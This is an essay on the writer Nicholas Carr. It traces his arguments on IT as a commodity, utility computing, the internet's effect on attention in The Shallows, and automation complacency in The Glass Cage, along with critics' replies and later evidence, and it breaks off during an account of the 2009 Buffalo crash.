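# Nicholas Carr: from business-technology writer to critic of automation

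## Harvard Business Review and the argument that IT is a commodity

Nicholas Carr (born 1959) is an American writer on technology, business and culture. He became known to executives in 2003, when he argued that computers no longer gave one company an advantage over another. General readers know him better for his later books on how the internet and automation affect their users. He took a BA at Dartmouth College and an MA in English and American literature and language at Harvard, then worked in management consulting before moving into business journalism. According to O'Reilly's *About the Author*, he held senior posts at the *Harvard Business Review* between 1997 and 2003. He was its executive editor and, for most of 2002, its acting editor.

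Carr's books are *Does IT Matter?* (2004), *The Big Switch* (2008), *The Shallows* (2010, a Pulitzer Prize finalist), *The Glass Cage* (2014), the essay collection *Utopia Is Creepy* (2016) and *Superbloom* (2025). In 2015 the Media Ecology Association gave him its Neil Postman Award for Career Achievement in Public Intellectual Activity, which he lists in his own biography. He was a visiting professor of sociology at Williams College in 2019. He wrote the blog Rough Type for about twenty years and started a Substack newsletter, New Cartographies, in 2024.

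Carr's concern with people dates back to at least 1999, when he wondered whether life in "virtual companies" might leave workers "efficient and adaptable but without substance", as Rob Lucas quotes in a long New Left Review essay on his work. But the article that made Carr's name was about capital budgets.

### The argument of "IT Doesn't Matter"

*IT Doesn't Matter* (Carr, 2003) opens with the growth in corporate spending on information technology. IT accounted for less than 5 percent of American companies' capital expenditure in 1965, 15 percent after the personal computer arrived in the early 1980s, and nearly 50 percent by the end of the 1990s. Carr argued that this spending reflected a mistaken, though reasonable and even intuitive, assumption that the strategic value of computers had risen as they became more powerful and more common.

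Carr starts from ordinary strategy theory. A company has a competitive advantage when it earns more than its rivals because it has something they cannot easily copy. Such an advantage depends on scarcity. A resource that every firm in the industry can buy may be indispensable, but it gives none of them an advantage over the others.

Carr distinguished proprietary technologies from infrastructural ones. Proprietary technologies stay scarce because a company can own them. A drug firm with a patent on a compound, for example, can keep competitors from using it for years. Infrastructural technologies, such as railways, telegraph lines and electric power, yield far more value when everyone shares them than when one company uses them alone. Carr asked readers to imagine an early nineteenth-century manufacturer that held all the rights to the railroad. The firm could run private lines between its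 suppliers and its factories and might do well out of them, but the wider economy would gain very little compared with what an open network would bring. Carr thought this difference in value makes sharing inevitable.

Carr argued that early adopters could still gain an advantage before a technology became widely shared. While a technology is expensive, unstandardised or physically hard to reach, a company can treat it as proprietary. At the turn of the twentieth century, for example, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts put its factory near Niagara Falls, next to one of the first big hydroelectric plants. Other firms gained by understanding the technology sooner. Many manufacturers first used an electric generator to drive the same pulleys and gears that a waterwheel had driven, but the smarter ones put a motor in each machine and removed the gearing.

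Then investment surges, and the opportunity to gain an advantage from the technology ends. The world's railway track grew from 17,424 kilometres in 1846 to 309,641 in 1876. Prices fall, users settle on common standards, and good practice spreads until builders make it part of the infrastructure itself, as when they began constructing factories with power outlets throughout.

Carr argued that computing was bound to follow this course, and faster. Computers carry information much as railways carry goods, so an isolated system is worth little. Copying software costs almost nothing, which makes it foolish for most firms to write their own, and a firm that buys a generic application also adopts a generic way of working. The price of processing power had dropped from $480 per million instructions per second in 1978 to $4 in 1995. Storing, processing and moving data had become an expense that all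 companies shared, and it did not set any of them apart.

American Hospital Supply, a distributor of medical goods, was his main example. In 1976 it introduced ASAP, a system that let hospital purchasing agents order through terminals linked to the company's mainframe. Hospitals adopted it quickly because it let them hold less stock, and for several years no other distributor offered electronic ordering. From 1978 to 1983 the company's sales rose 13 percent a year and its profits 18 percent, well above industry averages. Within a decade personal computers, packaged software and networking standards had made closed systems unattractive to customers and costly to run, and rivals mostly bypassed ASAP instead of copying it. By the early 1990s senior executives at Baxter International, the company created by American Hospital Supply's merger, regarded the system as "a millstone around their necks".

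From all this Carr drew three rules for managers:

- Spend less.
- Follow, don't lead.
- Focus on vulnerabilities, not opportunities.

Carr's argument for spending less on IT rested partly on a 2002 comparison of 7,500 large American companies by the consulting firm Alinean. The 25 companies with the highest economic returns spent 0.8 percent of revenue on IT, while the typical company spent 3.7 percent. Carr also favored waiting to buy, because computing power kept getting cheaper and impatient competitors would find the faults first. He thought a network failure or security breach could now stop a company working, just as a short power cut can, even though no company builds its strategy on electricity.

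The Alinean numbers are weaker evidence than Carr took them to be. Picking out the 25 best performers doesn't show why they did well, and a company with unusually high revenue will have a low ratio of IT spending to revenue regardless of how much its computers helped.

His sense of timing was even less reliable. Carr conceded that nobody could say exactly when a buildout ends, but he took the glut of fibre-optic cable, falling prices and the burst investment bubble as signs that this one was much closer to its end than its beginning. He wrote that most of the industry upheavals computers would cause had probably already happened or were under way, but the smartphone and streaming video came later. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on this forecast, because later innovations may also spread to every competitor, but they do make his advice to "follow, don't lead" riskier than it sounded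 in 2003.

### Replies from the industry

Carr logged the reactions to his article as they came in on a page of his website, also titled *IT Doesn't Matter*. Craig Barrett of Intel insisted that IT infrastructure was critical to competitiveness. Bill Gates told a Microsoft summit that anyone who thought IT didn't matter must believe that the flow of information was already perfect or could not be improved. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, answered with "hogwash", and Carly Fiorina of Hewlett-Packard called Carr "dead wrong".

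These people sold computers, software and chips, and most of what they said missed the point, because Carr had never denied that IT was necessary or that it would keep improving. He told Barrett that IT was "essential to competitiveness but inconsequential to strategic advantage", and he told Gates that competitors would quickly copy any improvement. When the head of a software company told *Fortune* that "several" leading Fortune 100 firms were using his product to differentiate themselves, Carr wondered how much it could differentiate them if several of them had it.

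The title made the confusion easy. Steven Alter, a professor of information systems, parodied the argument in a letter to the magazine by arguing that kidneys don't matter, because nearly everyone has them and chief executives with superior kidneys do no better than the rest.

John Seely Brown, formerly chief scientist at Xerox, and the consultant John Hagel wrote the reply that deserves the most attention, because they accepted much of Carr's argument. They agreed that companies had overspent and that IT by itself rarely if ever set a firm apart. But they argued that the insight to change business practices around IT remained scarce. They cited a 2001 McKinsey study that found a significant link between IT investment and productivity in only six of 59 industries. In those six, one or more companies had changed how they worked and forced the others to follow. Wal-Mart held a productivity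 lead of around 40 percent by moving on to the next innovation while competitors adopted its previous one.

Brown and Hagel also disputed the historical parallel. They argued that railways and electric power each arrived in a fairly short period, settled into a dominant design and then improved slowly. Computing had kept improving quickly and had gone through several architectures, each with new possibilities that firms had to learn to use. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School wrote that trains became about six times faster over 80 years, while the cost performance of computing improved by a factor of roughly ten million in 40 years.

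Carr answered that he found nothing in the letters to contradict him. He argued that the way companies organise their work has always set them apart, but that this does not make their information systems the source of the difference. Managers, he said, should assume that the technology is generic and that the more tightly an advantage depends on it, the sooner the advantage will disappear. He did apologise for writing that IT management should become "boring".

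This answer works against the vendors, but it leaves most of the disagreement with Brown and Hagel unsettled. If a company can stay ahead by repeatedly reworking its business around new computing, then IT is part of what its rivals fail to match, even though they can buy every component. The remaining question, whether many companies can do that, is empirical, and in 2003 both sides were arguing from individual cases.

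### *Does IT Matter?* and the evidence on competition

Carr expanded the article into a book the following year. Steve Lohr, a *New York Times* technology reporter, reviewed it in *Does Nick Carr Matter?*, published in strategy+business, and judged the central thesis sound but the thinking flawed, at times seriously. The book added a comparison between enterprise software and machine tools. Factories once made their own tools, but after specialist vendors took over, each innovation reached all manufacturers at the same time. Carr saw the same happening to packaged software for supply chains and customer records. He also addressed Wal-Mart and Dell, whose success seemed to contradict his thesis. He argued that Wal-Mart's edge now came from its scale and Dell's from selling direct and building to order, with IT in support. The book also added a fourth rule to the earlier three, advising companies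 to innovate when risks are low.

The book also gave more room to software economics. Software is expensive to write and cheap to distribute, so firms save money by pooling their needs. Because code never wears out, vendors have to push upgrades that many customers don't want. As Lucas reports the argument, standard packages make companies' working methods more alike, which erodes even advantages that had nothing to do with computers.

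Lohr's sharpest objection was to a sentence in the preface, where Carr conceded that skill in using IT might become more important as the technology itself lost strategic value. Lohr pointed out that nobody says this about electricity or the telephone, and that no company hires consultants to help it use them. A computer is a universal machine that people can program for new tasks, so one part of the industry may mature while another begins. Investment in computing had already boomed and crashed in the late 1960s and again in the mid-1980s, and the buildout continued after both crashes. Google was also a difficulty for Carr's argument, since its lead rested on better search technology.

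Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, Andrew McAfee of Harvard Business School and colleagues looked for evidence beyond anecdotes. *Scale without Mass* (2007) compared American industries that used IT heavily with those that used less of it, before and after the mid-1990s, when companies began buying large integrated software systems. It measured concentration, or how far a few big firms dominate an industry, and turbulence, or how much firms' rankings by sales or market value change from year to year. McAfee explained in Social Media Today that if IT were simply a cost that everyone bears, heavier spending on it should not change the pattern of competition.

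Turbulence rose substantially from the 1990s, and IT-intensive industries accounted for most of the increase, especially after 1996. Those industries also became more concentrated than the others, which reversed the earlier trend. McAfee and Brynjolfsson added a third measure, performance spread, in a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, which IT Jungle's *As I See It* (2008) summarised. Performance spread is the gap between an industry's strong and weak performers.

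Their explanation rests on the difference between copying a process within a company and copying it from another company. In 2002 the pharmacy chain CVS found that 17 percent of prescriptions ran into problems at the insurance check, which its system performed after the customer had left. CVS moved the check to when the customer handed in the prescription, built the change into its software, and had the new routine running in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year. Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme in 2000 to adopt many of Wal-Mart's processes, but it wrote off $130 million of the related assets a year later and declared bankruptcy in January 2002. Competitors can buy the software, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that training and practices specific to the firm account for 80 percent or more of the cost of such a project.

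The turbulence hurts Carr's argument less than it first appears. He had said all along that leads that depend on IT were transient, and if they disappear quickly, rankings ought to change often. Concentration is harder for him to explain, because an input that favours nobody should not help big firms pull further ahead. In 2003 he had credited Wal-Mart and Dell with turning temporary technological leads into lasting ones, but he treated this as something that happened in "a few cases".

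The 2007 comparison relies on industry averages, so it cannot rule out that IT-heavy industries differed from the rest after 1996 for other reasons, such as the dot-com boom. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, a later working paper by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, partly addresses this problem with statistical methods that aim to separate cause from correlation. Its results suggest that IT does raise concentration, and that it benefits larger firms disproportionately because it helps them repeat their processes across more sites and markets. On this evidence, Carr was right that a company cannot gain an advantage just by buying widely available technology, but wrong to infer that IT does not change competition between firms.

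Lucas objects in New Left Review that Carr uses the word "shared" for two quite different things. A desktop computer is shared in the sense that everyone can buy one, because competition and mass production have made it cheap and standard. Lucas finds nothing special in that, since the same happened to refrigerators and microwaves. A railway or telephone network is shared in a stronger sense, since many parties use the same system, and it would hardly be infrastructure if they did not. Carr's price figures are for goods that became cheap, but he bases his claim that sharing is inevitable on the history of networks.

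Neither Facebook nor Google fits Carr's division between proprietary and infrastructural technology. Facebook built a social-media monopoly on masses of standard hardware that anyone could have bought. Google's data centres are part of the internet's infrastructure, yet they are secret, privately owned and very hard to replicate. Lucas also thinks the core claim is close to a truism, since no firm gains a lasting edge just by buying what its competitors can also buy, and he calls the book a sledgehammer for a small nut. That seems a little unfair, because in 2003 many boards were spending as though such purchases would give them a lasting edge.

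### Computing as a utility

Carr also predicted in the article that companies would stop owning much of their computing and would buy it over the internet, as they bought power. This prediction drew less attention than the article's title. He developed it in "The End of Corporate Computing", a 2005 article for *MIT Sloan Management Review* that he later reprinted on his blog, Rough Type (2015). Computing that companies buy as a service from large central suppliers was then called utility computing and is now called the cloud.

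Carr again used electricity as his model. In 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants and only 3,600 central stations, because early current travelled about a mile and factories needed more power than small utilities could provide. Alternating current and large turbines solved both problems. Samuel Insull, a former adviser to Thomas Edison, then developed the business in Chicago. A utility serving many customers could keep its generators busier than any single factory could, so it could sell power for less than the factory spent making its own. Insull metered usage, cut rates for big customers and persuaded manufacturers to shut down their generating plants. Utilities produced 40 percent of the country's electricity in 1907 and 80 percent by 1930.

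In 2005 Carr compared corporate computing to the dynamos that factories had once run to generate their own electricity. One study of about 1,000 servers in six corporate data centres found that most used 10 to 35 percent of their processing power. IBM put the figure for desktop computers at 5 percent. Thousands of companies were paying for the same kinds of idle equipment and for similar staff to look after it. Carr expected software that pooled different machines to join incompatible equipment into one system, as current converters had done for electricity. He thought computing suited the utility model better than electricity did in one respect, because a computing utility could run customers' applications as well as the machines underneath them, while an electric utility could not centralise the lamps and motors that used its power.

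Carr foresaw the cloud industry better than he foresaw that Amazon would lead it. His 2005 list of possible suppliers included "even Amazon.com", but only after IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun. When Amazon first published results for its cloud division in 2015, Carr called it an $8 billion business.

The change came more slowly than the title implied. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Finishing Off IT*, an early response, pointed to companies that were taking essential functions back into their own IT departments. In *The end of corporate computing, revisited*, Carr (2010) called his prose "a little breathless". When a reader objected that two huge employers still ran their own machines, he replied that the transition would probably take large companies a couple of decades.

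*The Big Switch* (2008) extended Carr's comparison of IT with electricity to book length, and its second half covers how information differs from electric current. Unlike units of current, one company's data is not interchangeable with another's, which raises questions of privacy and security that electricity does not. Responding to readers on Rough Type in 2015, Carr added that people gain from exchanging information as well as from receiving it cheaply, and that a central supplier learns about its customers from what it stores and can lock them in. If customers cannot easily leave, they are not buying a commodity, even if the servers are standard.

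Lucas found another flaw in the analogy. Electricity companies earn their money by selling electricity. Amazon does charge for computing and storage, but Google gives most of its services away and earns its revenue from marketing. Carr's history of power companies offers little guide to a business whose income depends on what it can do with its users' attention and data.

The book also made an early argument that computers would not create jobs as electrification had. Electrification destroyed some factory jobs but helped create a large class of clerical and managerial ones. Computers increase the amount of information to process, but they can do much of the processing themselves. Carr therefore thought office workers now faced the replacement that had earlier threatened manual workers, without as many new jobs to move into. He expected continuous displacement to hold wages down while the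 few people who controlled the big data centres grew extremely rich. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review expected many readers to find the book's conclusions "unconvincingly dark".

Carr took his evidence from the media, where American publishing and broadcasting jobs fell 13 percent between 2001 and 2007. Web-related employment, which might have absorbed the losses, fell 29 percent. Lucas extended the count to about 2012 and found that jobs in publishing outside the internet had fallen by almost 30 percent since 2001. These figures are accurate, but they start at the end of the dot-com boom, when web companies had hired far more people than they could keep, and they cover industries whose products were becoming free online. They are not evidence that office work in general was running out. The mechanism was the stronger part of the case. Earlier technologies created clerical work, which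 helped make up for the jobs they destroyed, but a machine that does the clerical work it generates doesn't create those jobs.

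## Rough Type, The Shallows and the effect of the internet on attention

Carr was worried about publishing jobs before he wrote *The Big Switch*. In October 2005, he posted an essay on Rough Type, the blog he had started that year, about what would happen to professional writers and editors once amateurs did similar work for free. He was still writing about the economics of an industry, in this case culture. The essay set off another debate, as Newswatch reported in *An Internet fed mostly by amateurs is frightening* (2005), two years after the one over IT.

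### Web 2.0 and Wikipedia

"Web 2.0" was the fashionable name for blogs, Wikipedia and other services whose users supply the content. Carr began *The amorality of Web 2.0*, on Rough Type, with the religious language that admirers used about the web. Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, for example, had compared the web's first decade to the age of Confucius and Zoroaster. Carr objected that people who treat the web as a moral force stop asking whether its effects are good. He regarded it as an amoral set of machines that could make culture better or worse.

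Carr used Wikipedia as his test case. He quoted long passages from its entries on Bill Gates and Jane Fonda and called the first one "garbage". The Institute for the Future of the Book, in *nicholas carr on "the amorality of web 2.0"* (2005), complained that the quotations were highly selective. Carr replied in the comments under his post that readers should judge an encyclopedia by its weakest entries and that these were the first two he had opened, though two entries are still a very small sample.

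Carr's economic argument doesn't depend on Wikipedia being as bad as he thought. Wikipedia costs nothing, and Carr held that "free trumps quality all the time", so he expected professional encyclopedia writers to lose their work. He expected the same at newspapers, which can pay for months of reporting that may come to nothing and can employ editors to check it. More free amateur writing could therefore leave readers with less to choose from. David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator, agreed with much of this in the comments. He called *Encyclopaedia Britannica* consistently excellent but doomed, because it was expensive and competed with something free and apparently adequate. Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012.

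Carr next criticized the people who ran Wikipedia. In 2006 he published *The death of Wikipedia* on Rough Type, after administrators began to "semi-protect" some pages, which stopped unregistered users and accounts less than four days old from editing them. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, replied in the comments that semi-protection covered 154 of 1,151,768 articles, or about one in 7,500, and that it mostly replaced an older and stricter lock. Carr had to correct his post because there had never been a time when anyone could edit everything. He then said that the ideal that had died was the belief that quality simply emerges from a crowd without a formal editorial structure. Wales had the stronger argument about openness, but Carr's point about structure was still valid, though more modest than his headline.

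Carr made the point again in *Emergent bureaucracy*, another Rough Type post, which drew on an interview with three senior Wikipedians. The rules for deleting an entry had grown to 37 pages plus 20 subcategories. One of the three, Elisabeth Bauer, said that a single author or a few authors with expertise typically wrote the best articles. Carr took this as proof of his "Law of the Wiki", that "output quality declines as the number of contributors increases". Her remark doesn't prove that, because an expert may write the substance of an article while dozens of other people improve it. A commenter who looked at three featured articles found 15 to 20 editors behind the last 50 changes. By August 2007 Carr was calling the administrators "wikicrats".

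His complaint about the concentration of web traffic has aged better. In a *Guardian* column of May 2007, reprinted as *Web being carved up into info plantations*, Carr used traffic figures that the blogger Richard MacManus had compiled. The number of internet domains grew from 2.9 million to 5.1 million in the five years to the end of 2006, yet the ten largest sites raised their share of page views from 31 to 40 percent. Carr blamed Google for part of this because its search engine ranked sites partly by how many others linked to them, so popular sites rose in the results and then attracted more links. He also tried ten searches himself. Wikipedia came first in two, and in all ten when he repeated them three years later, according to Mother Jones' *Is Wikipedia Eating the World?* MySpace, the biggest site in his 2007 figures, soon collapsed, but its users moved to another giant, and Carr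 was right to predict that there would be no revolt against the largest sites.

Carr reprinted 79 Rough Type posts in *Utopia Is Creepy* (2016), together with essays and reviews. The blog was mostly dormant in the last years before he moved to Substack.

### "Is Google Making Us Stupid?"

Carr had already suggested at the end of *The Big Switch* that heavy internet use might make people's thinking shallower. Lucas, in New Left Review, sees the same concern in both halves of Carr's career, the fate of people who make their living by reading and writing. The web was taking away their income, and Carr came to believe it was also weakening the concentration their work required.

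Carr told The Sun Magazine that when he sat down with a book, his mind wanted to behave as it did online, jumping about, clicking on links and checking e-mail. *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (Carr, 2008), his cover story for *The Atlantic*, opens with that experience and adds testimony from friends and bloggers, including a pathologist at the University of Michigan who could no longer read *War and Peace* and skimmed any blog post longer than three or four paragraphs.

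Carr admitted that such anecdotes prove little and that the long-term experiments had not yet been done. His best evidence at the time came from University College London, where researchers examined the computer logs of two sites that offered journal articles and e-books. Visitors typically read one or two pages before leaving for another source, and they rarely came back. But the logs don't show whether the web caused this. Researchers have always skimmed, and someone deciding which of forty papers to read properly should leave most of them quickly.

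The essay also makes an economic argument, which tended to get less attention than its claims about the brain. Frederick Winslow Taylor timed factory workers in the late nineteenth century to find the "one best method" for each job. Carr thought Google was doing the same for mental work by running thousands of experiments a day on how people find information. Google and its competitors also earn more when people view more pages, since each click brings data and a chance to show an advertisement, so they have a financial reason to discourage slow reading.

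In "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", Carr worried that people were losing the habit of following one argument for two hundred pages. He made no claim about IQ, although the title may suggest that the internet lowers intelligence. Somebody could get faster at finding and comparing facts, do as well as ever on an intelligence test, and still lose that habit. Carr called the web a godsend for his research and supposed that people might be reading more than they did in the 1970s. He also told readers to be sceptical of his scepticism, because Socrates had been right that writing would weaken memory but had failed to foresee how much else it would do.

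### The argument of *The Shallows*

*The Shallows* (2010) expanded the essay into a longer argument about how tools change their users. It begins with neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections in response to repeated behaviour. Neuroscientists once thought the adult brain was largely fixed. In the 1980s Michael Merzenich showed extensive reorganisation in monkeys' brains, and Eric Kandel found that when sea slugs get used to a repeated experience, specific connections between their nerve cells weaken. As Lucas reports Carr's argument in New Left Review, a strengthened connection makes the same behaviour easier to repeat. Carr therefore did not conclude that people can remake themselves at will, since bad habits can also become entrenched, while neglected skills weaken.

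Carr then argued that every tool for thinking has an "intellectual ethic", his term for the assumptions built into it about how a mind should work. His clearest example is the mechanical clock, which divided time into equal units. This helped scientists measure the world, and it also taught people to eat and sleep by the hour instead of by hunger and tiredness. A tool can have such effects even if neither its inventor nor its users intended them.

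Carr sees sustained attention as the ethic of the book. Early manuscripts ran words together, and readers usually had to sound them out. Once scribes put spaces between words, people could read silently and follow more complicated arguments. Gutenberg's press later spread this kind of reading beyond a small educated class.

Carr told Five Books that the web encourages "very rapid gathering of small bits of information" and discourages contemplation and deep reading. He attributed this partly to hyperlinks, because each one makes the reader decide whether to click, which he said imposes "a little cognitive load". Messages and advertisements add to that load. He argued that an overloaded reader has trouble connecting new material to what she already knows and storing it in long-term memory. If she spends hours a day reading this way, she becomes practised at skimming and loses practice at concentrating,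 which also affects how she reads print.

This last step matters most. Everyone agrees that it is hard to concentrate while e-mail is arriving, but Carr claims that the difficulty persists after the computer is off.

*The Shallows* was a finalist for the 2011 Pulitzer Prize in General Nonfiction. The citation on the Pulitzer *Finalist* page calls it "a thought provoking exploration of the Internet's physical and cultural consequences" and credits Carr with "rendering highly technical material intelligible to the general reader". Carr noted on Rough Type (2011) that the prize went to Siddhartha Mukherjee for *The Emperor of All Maladies*. The other finalist was S. C. Gwynne's *Empire of the Summer Moon*.

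### Taxi drivers, web searchers and hypertext

Three pieces of research carry much of the scientific weight in the book, and they support different steps of the argument.

Eleanor Maguire and colleagues at University College London published brain scans of 16 London taxi drivers in 2000. To get a licence, drivers must memorise the city's streets, which usually takes years. Compared with 50 men who did not drive taxis, the drivers had a larger posterior hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, and a smaller anterior one. The difference grew with years on the job. Carr used this as evidence that the brain changes with use and that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. Because the drivers were scanned only once, the study could not rule out that people with unusual brains become taxi drivers. In a 2011 study, Katherine Woollett and Maguire largely addressed this problem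 by scanning trainees before and after training. They found growth in those who qualified but not in those who failed. The first step of Carr's argument is therefore well supported, although neither study examined internet use.

Gary Small, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied web use more directly. He and his colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people aged 55 to 76, half of them experienced web users and half novices, while they read text and while they searched the web. During the searches, the experienced users showed activity across more than twice as much of the brain as the novices did, including in areas involved in decisions. Carr reported that after the novices practised for an hour a day for five days, their scans looked much like those of the experienced users. This supports the claim that web use quickly changes how the brain responds to the web.

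Small's study doesn't show harm. Carr read the extra activity as a sign that searching keeps the brain too busy making decisions for deep reading, but others could as easily call it healthy exercise. Small's team did not test how well anyone understood what they read. The two groups also had similar brain activity when they simply read text, which is awkward for Carr, because if years online had damaged the experienced users' reading, the damage might have shown up there.

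Diana DeStefano and Jo-Anne LeFevre, psychologists at Carleton University in Canada, reviewed 38 experiments on hypertext reading and found little support for the once-popular idea that links enrich reading. The extra decisions that links require tended to impair performance, especially for readers with low working-memory capacity and little knowledge of the subject. However, the results were mixed, and a clear hierarchical layout could help beginners.

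Scott Rosenberg, a journalist whose reply Crooked Timber (2010) quoted at length, pointed out that hypertext descends from both a practical tool for organising information and a literary experiment. The objection is a good one, because some of the experiments Carr cited broke up a short story with links, which is an odd way to present a story and reveals little about how people read a news article that links to its sources. Even the better experiments measured people only while the links were in front of them. They support Carr's claim that the web is a poor place to read, but they didn't measure how the same people read a novel.

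### Pinker, Battelle and Lucas

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, attacked the appeal to brain plasticity in a *New York Times* op-ed, *Mind Over Mass Media* (2010). He granted that learning changes the brain, but wrote that experience does not remake its basic capacity to process information and that people who practise one thing mostly get better at that thing. He also argued that if digital media damaged thought, science would be in decline, but that it was flourishing.

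Carr answered on his blog that Pinker had offered mostly opinion and anecdote. He also thought Pinker had an axe to grind, since research on plasticity challenged Pinker's commitment to evolutionary psychology. That may be so, but it doesn't answer Pinker's objection. Carr's own *Atlantic* essay contained a better reply, drawn from the developmental psychologist Maryanne Wolf, that reading is not an instinct like speech and has to be learned. If deep reading is a learned skill, people can lose it through lack of practice even if their basic mental capacities stay exactly as Pinker describes them. The brain scans add little to this version of the argument, though, since the idea that people get worse at what they stop doing was plausible before researchers scanned taxi drivers' brains.

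John Battelle, a founding editor of *Wired*, replied to the *Atlantic* essay by describing his own experience. When he spent hours following links, skimming hundreds of pages and reading a few closely, he felt that his brain was lighting up and that he was getting smarter. Carr quoted this in *The Shallows* and said he recognised the feeling, but he thought it was pleasant enough to distract people from the web's deeper effects. Both men had started from introspection, which could not settle the matter.

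Lucas makes the most serious objection, because he is willing to grant the neuroscience. In New Left Review he argues that Carr studies one user and one tool, which he calls the "standpoint of the user-interface designer". That is a sensible way to find out whether a web page is hard to read, but a poor basis for a history of the decline of the literary mind. Insecure jobs and work that continues at home also make it hard to sit quietly with a book, and buying a device without links won't give a reader more time or peace. Lucas makes the same point about Gutenberg. A commercial trade in manuscripts had been growing since the end of the twelfth century, so the press met existing demand from readers.

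Carr had expected the charge of technological determinism. He answered in *The Shallows* that individuals choose their tools, and social and economic conditions affect the choice, but humanity never collectively decided to adopt the clock or the internet, and a technology is hard to refuse once it takes hold. Lucas accepts this but says it leaves out how much of the change is due to the tool and how much to everything else. *The Shallows* offers no way to tell. Lucas is a little hard on Carr in one respect, since the *Atlantic* essay did name an economic cause, the profit that companies make from distraction. In one of his last posts on Rough Type, Carr himself wrote that the book told only part of the story. It was written when smartphones were still new, and it covered personal effects but not social and political ones.

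### Later tests

Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies, with about 170,000 participants, in *Don't Throw Away Your Printed Books* (2018). People understood a text somewhat better on paper than on a screen, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap was larger under time pressure, and it grew between 2000 and 2017, although greater familiarity with screens might have been expected to shrink it. These results fit Carr's account, but the advantage appeared for informational texts and not for purely narrative ones, and Carr's favourite example of lost concentration was a novel, *War and Peace*. The texts were also similar in both formats, so links can't explain the difference.

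Carr needs evidence about habits, and Lidia Altamura and colleagues looked for it in a 2023 meta-analysis of some 470,000 people. Those who did more leisure reading on screens had very slightly better comprehension overall, but the link was much weaker than the one earlier research had found for printed books. Among younger pupils, the relationship was negative. Screen time may displace better reading practice, or weak readers may prefer screens, and correlations can't show which. Still, if comprehension had generally collapsed among people who read a lot online, the study should have found a clearer negative result.

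The closest thing to a direct test of attention is a randomised trial that Noah Castelo and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They asked 467 smartphone users to install an app that blocked all mobile internet for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and participants could go online on a computer. One group started at once, while the other waited and served as the comparison. Blocking mobile internet improved performance on a computer task that measures sustained attention, by an amount the researchers compared to being about ten years younger. Mental health and well-being also improved.

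This is better evidence than anything Carr had in 2010, because the researchers randomly chose who lost access first. But only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for most of the two weeks, everyone knew which group they were in, and people who volunteer for such a trial probably already want to use their phones less. The participants also spent more time exercising, outdoors and with other people, any of which might have helped. And the task required them to watch a stream of changing images, which is quite different from reading a Tolstoy novel.

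If the result holds up, it supports Carr's view that constant access to the internet weakens attention even when people are doing something else. It also makes the damage look less permanent than talk of rewired brains suggested, since two weeks were enough to undo some of it.

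## The Glass Cage: complacency, bias and loss of skill

In *The Shallows*, Carr worried about computers that interrupt people while they think. His next book, *The Glass Cage: Automation and Us* (2014), was about computers that do people's work for them. He first made the book's argument in *All Can Be Lost* (Carr, 2013), an essay in *The Atlantic* that he lists on his website as "The Great Forgetting".

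The title plays on "glass cockpit", the term for a flight deck where digital screens have replaced the old dials. On a typical passenger flight, Carr wrote, a pilot holds the controls for about three minutes and spends much of the rest of the flight watching screens and entering data. He thought doctors, architects and accountants were starting to work in a similar way. He had worried in *The Big Switch* about people who lose their jobs to computers, and he now asked what happens to those who keep their jobs and share the work with a machine.

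### Complacency, bias and a ship off course

Carr argued that most people believe what automation researchers call the substitution myth, the mistaken idea that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. When an autopilot takes over the steering, for example, the pilot has the new job of monitoring it.

People do this new job badly in two ways. In automation complacency, their attention drifts because they trust the machine to handle whatever comes up. In automation bias, they give the machine's output too much weight, even against other evidence. Over a longer period, deskilling can also occur, where people lose an ability, or fail to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it.

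One of Carr's cases helps to tell these apart. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when its GPS antenna stopped working properly. The automated navigation system carried on with bad data. The ship drifted off course for about 30 hours, despite clear signs that something was wrong, and ran aground on a sandbar near Nantucket. A review of the book in The New Atlantis notes that nobody was hurt but that the accident cost the cruise company millions.

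An officer is complacent if he stops checking the ship's position because the computer has always been right. He shows automation bias if he sees lights where the chart shows open water and still believes the display. He is deskilled if he can't work out the position without GPS, though nothing in Carr's account shows that this crew was deskilled. Anyone who assumed that officers would keep watch as carefully after a computer took over the steering believed the substitution myth.

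In a 2015 post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Automation Loop and its Negative Consequences*, John Danaher, an Irish academic who writes about law and technology, suggested a rule for telling complacency from bias. He associates complacency with systems that run themselves while a person supervises, and bias with systems that advise a person who still has to decide. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is of the second kind. The marks usually help, but Carr reported that radiologists may give unmarked areas only a quick look and miss an early tumour. The rule is useful but not strict, since a supervisor on a ship's bridge can easily suffer from both.

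### When the autopilot disconnects

Carr made two arguments against careless automation, and they need different evidence. One is about outcomes. Automation tends to make operators less attentive, so they are unprepared when the machine fails. Carr took much of this argument from "Ironies of Automation," a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist at University College London.

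Bainbridge argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable ironically help to make them so by giving them as little to do as possible. The designers cannot automate everything, so someone has to stay and watch for trouble. But research going back to the radar operators of the Second World War suggests that people struggle to concentrate on an unchanging display for more than half an hour. Skills also deteriorate without use. When something goes wrong, an operator who is distracted and out of practice has to take over at the hardest moment.

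Carr wrote that complacency and bias tend to become more severe as a system becomes more reliable. This makes sense, because pilots would stay alert if their autopilot failed every hour.

Carr's main evidence was two crashes in 2009. On 12 February a Continental Connection turboprop, operated by Colgan Air, was approaching Buffalo on autopilot when its stick shaker went off, which shakes the pilot's controls to warn that the plane is close to a stall. In a stall, the wings stop producing enough lift. The autopilot disconnected. The captain should have pushed the nose down to gain speed, but he pulled it up, and the plane stalled and fell onto a house. The crash killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground, according to *Loss of Control on Approach*, a summary by the NTSB, the American accident investigators.

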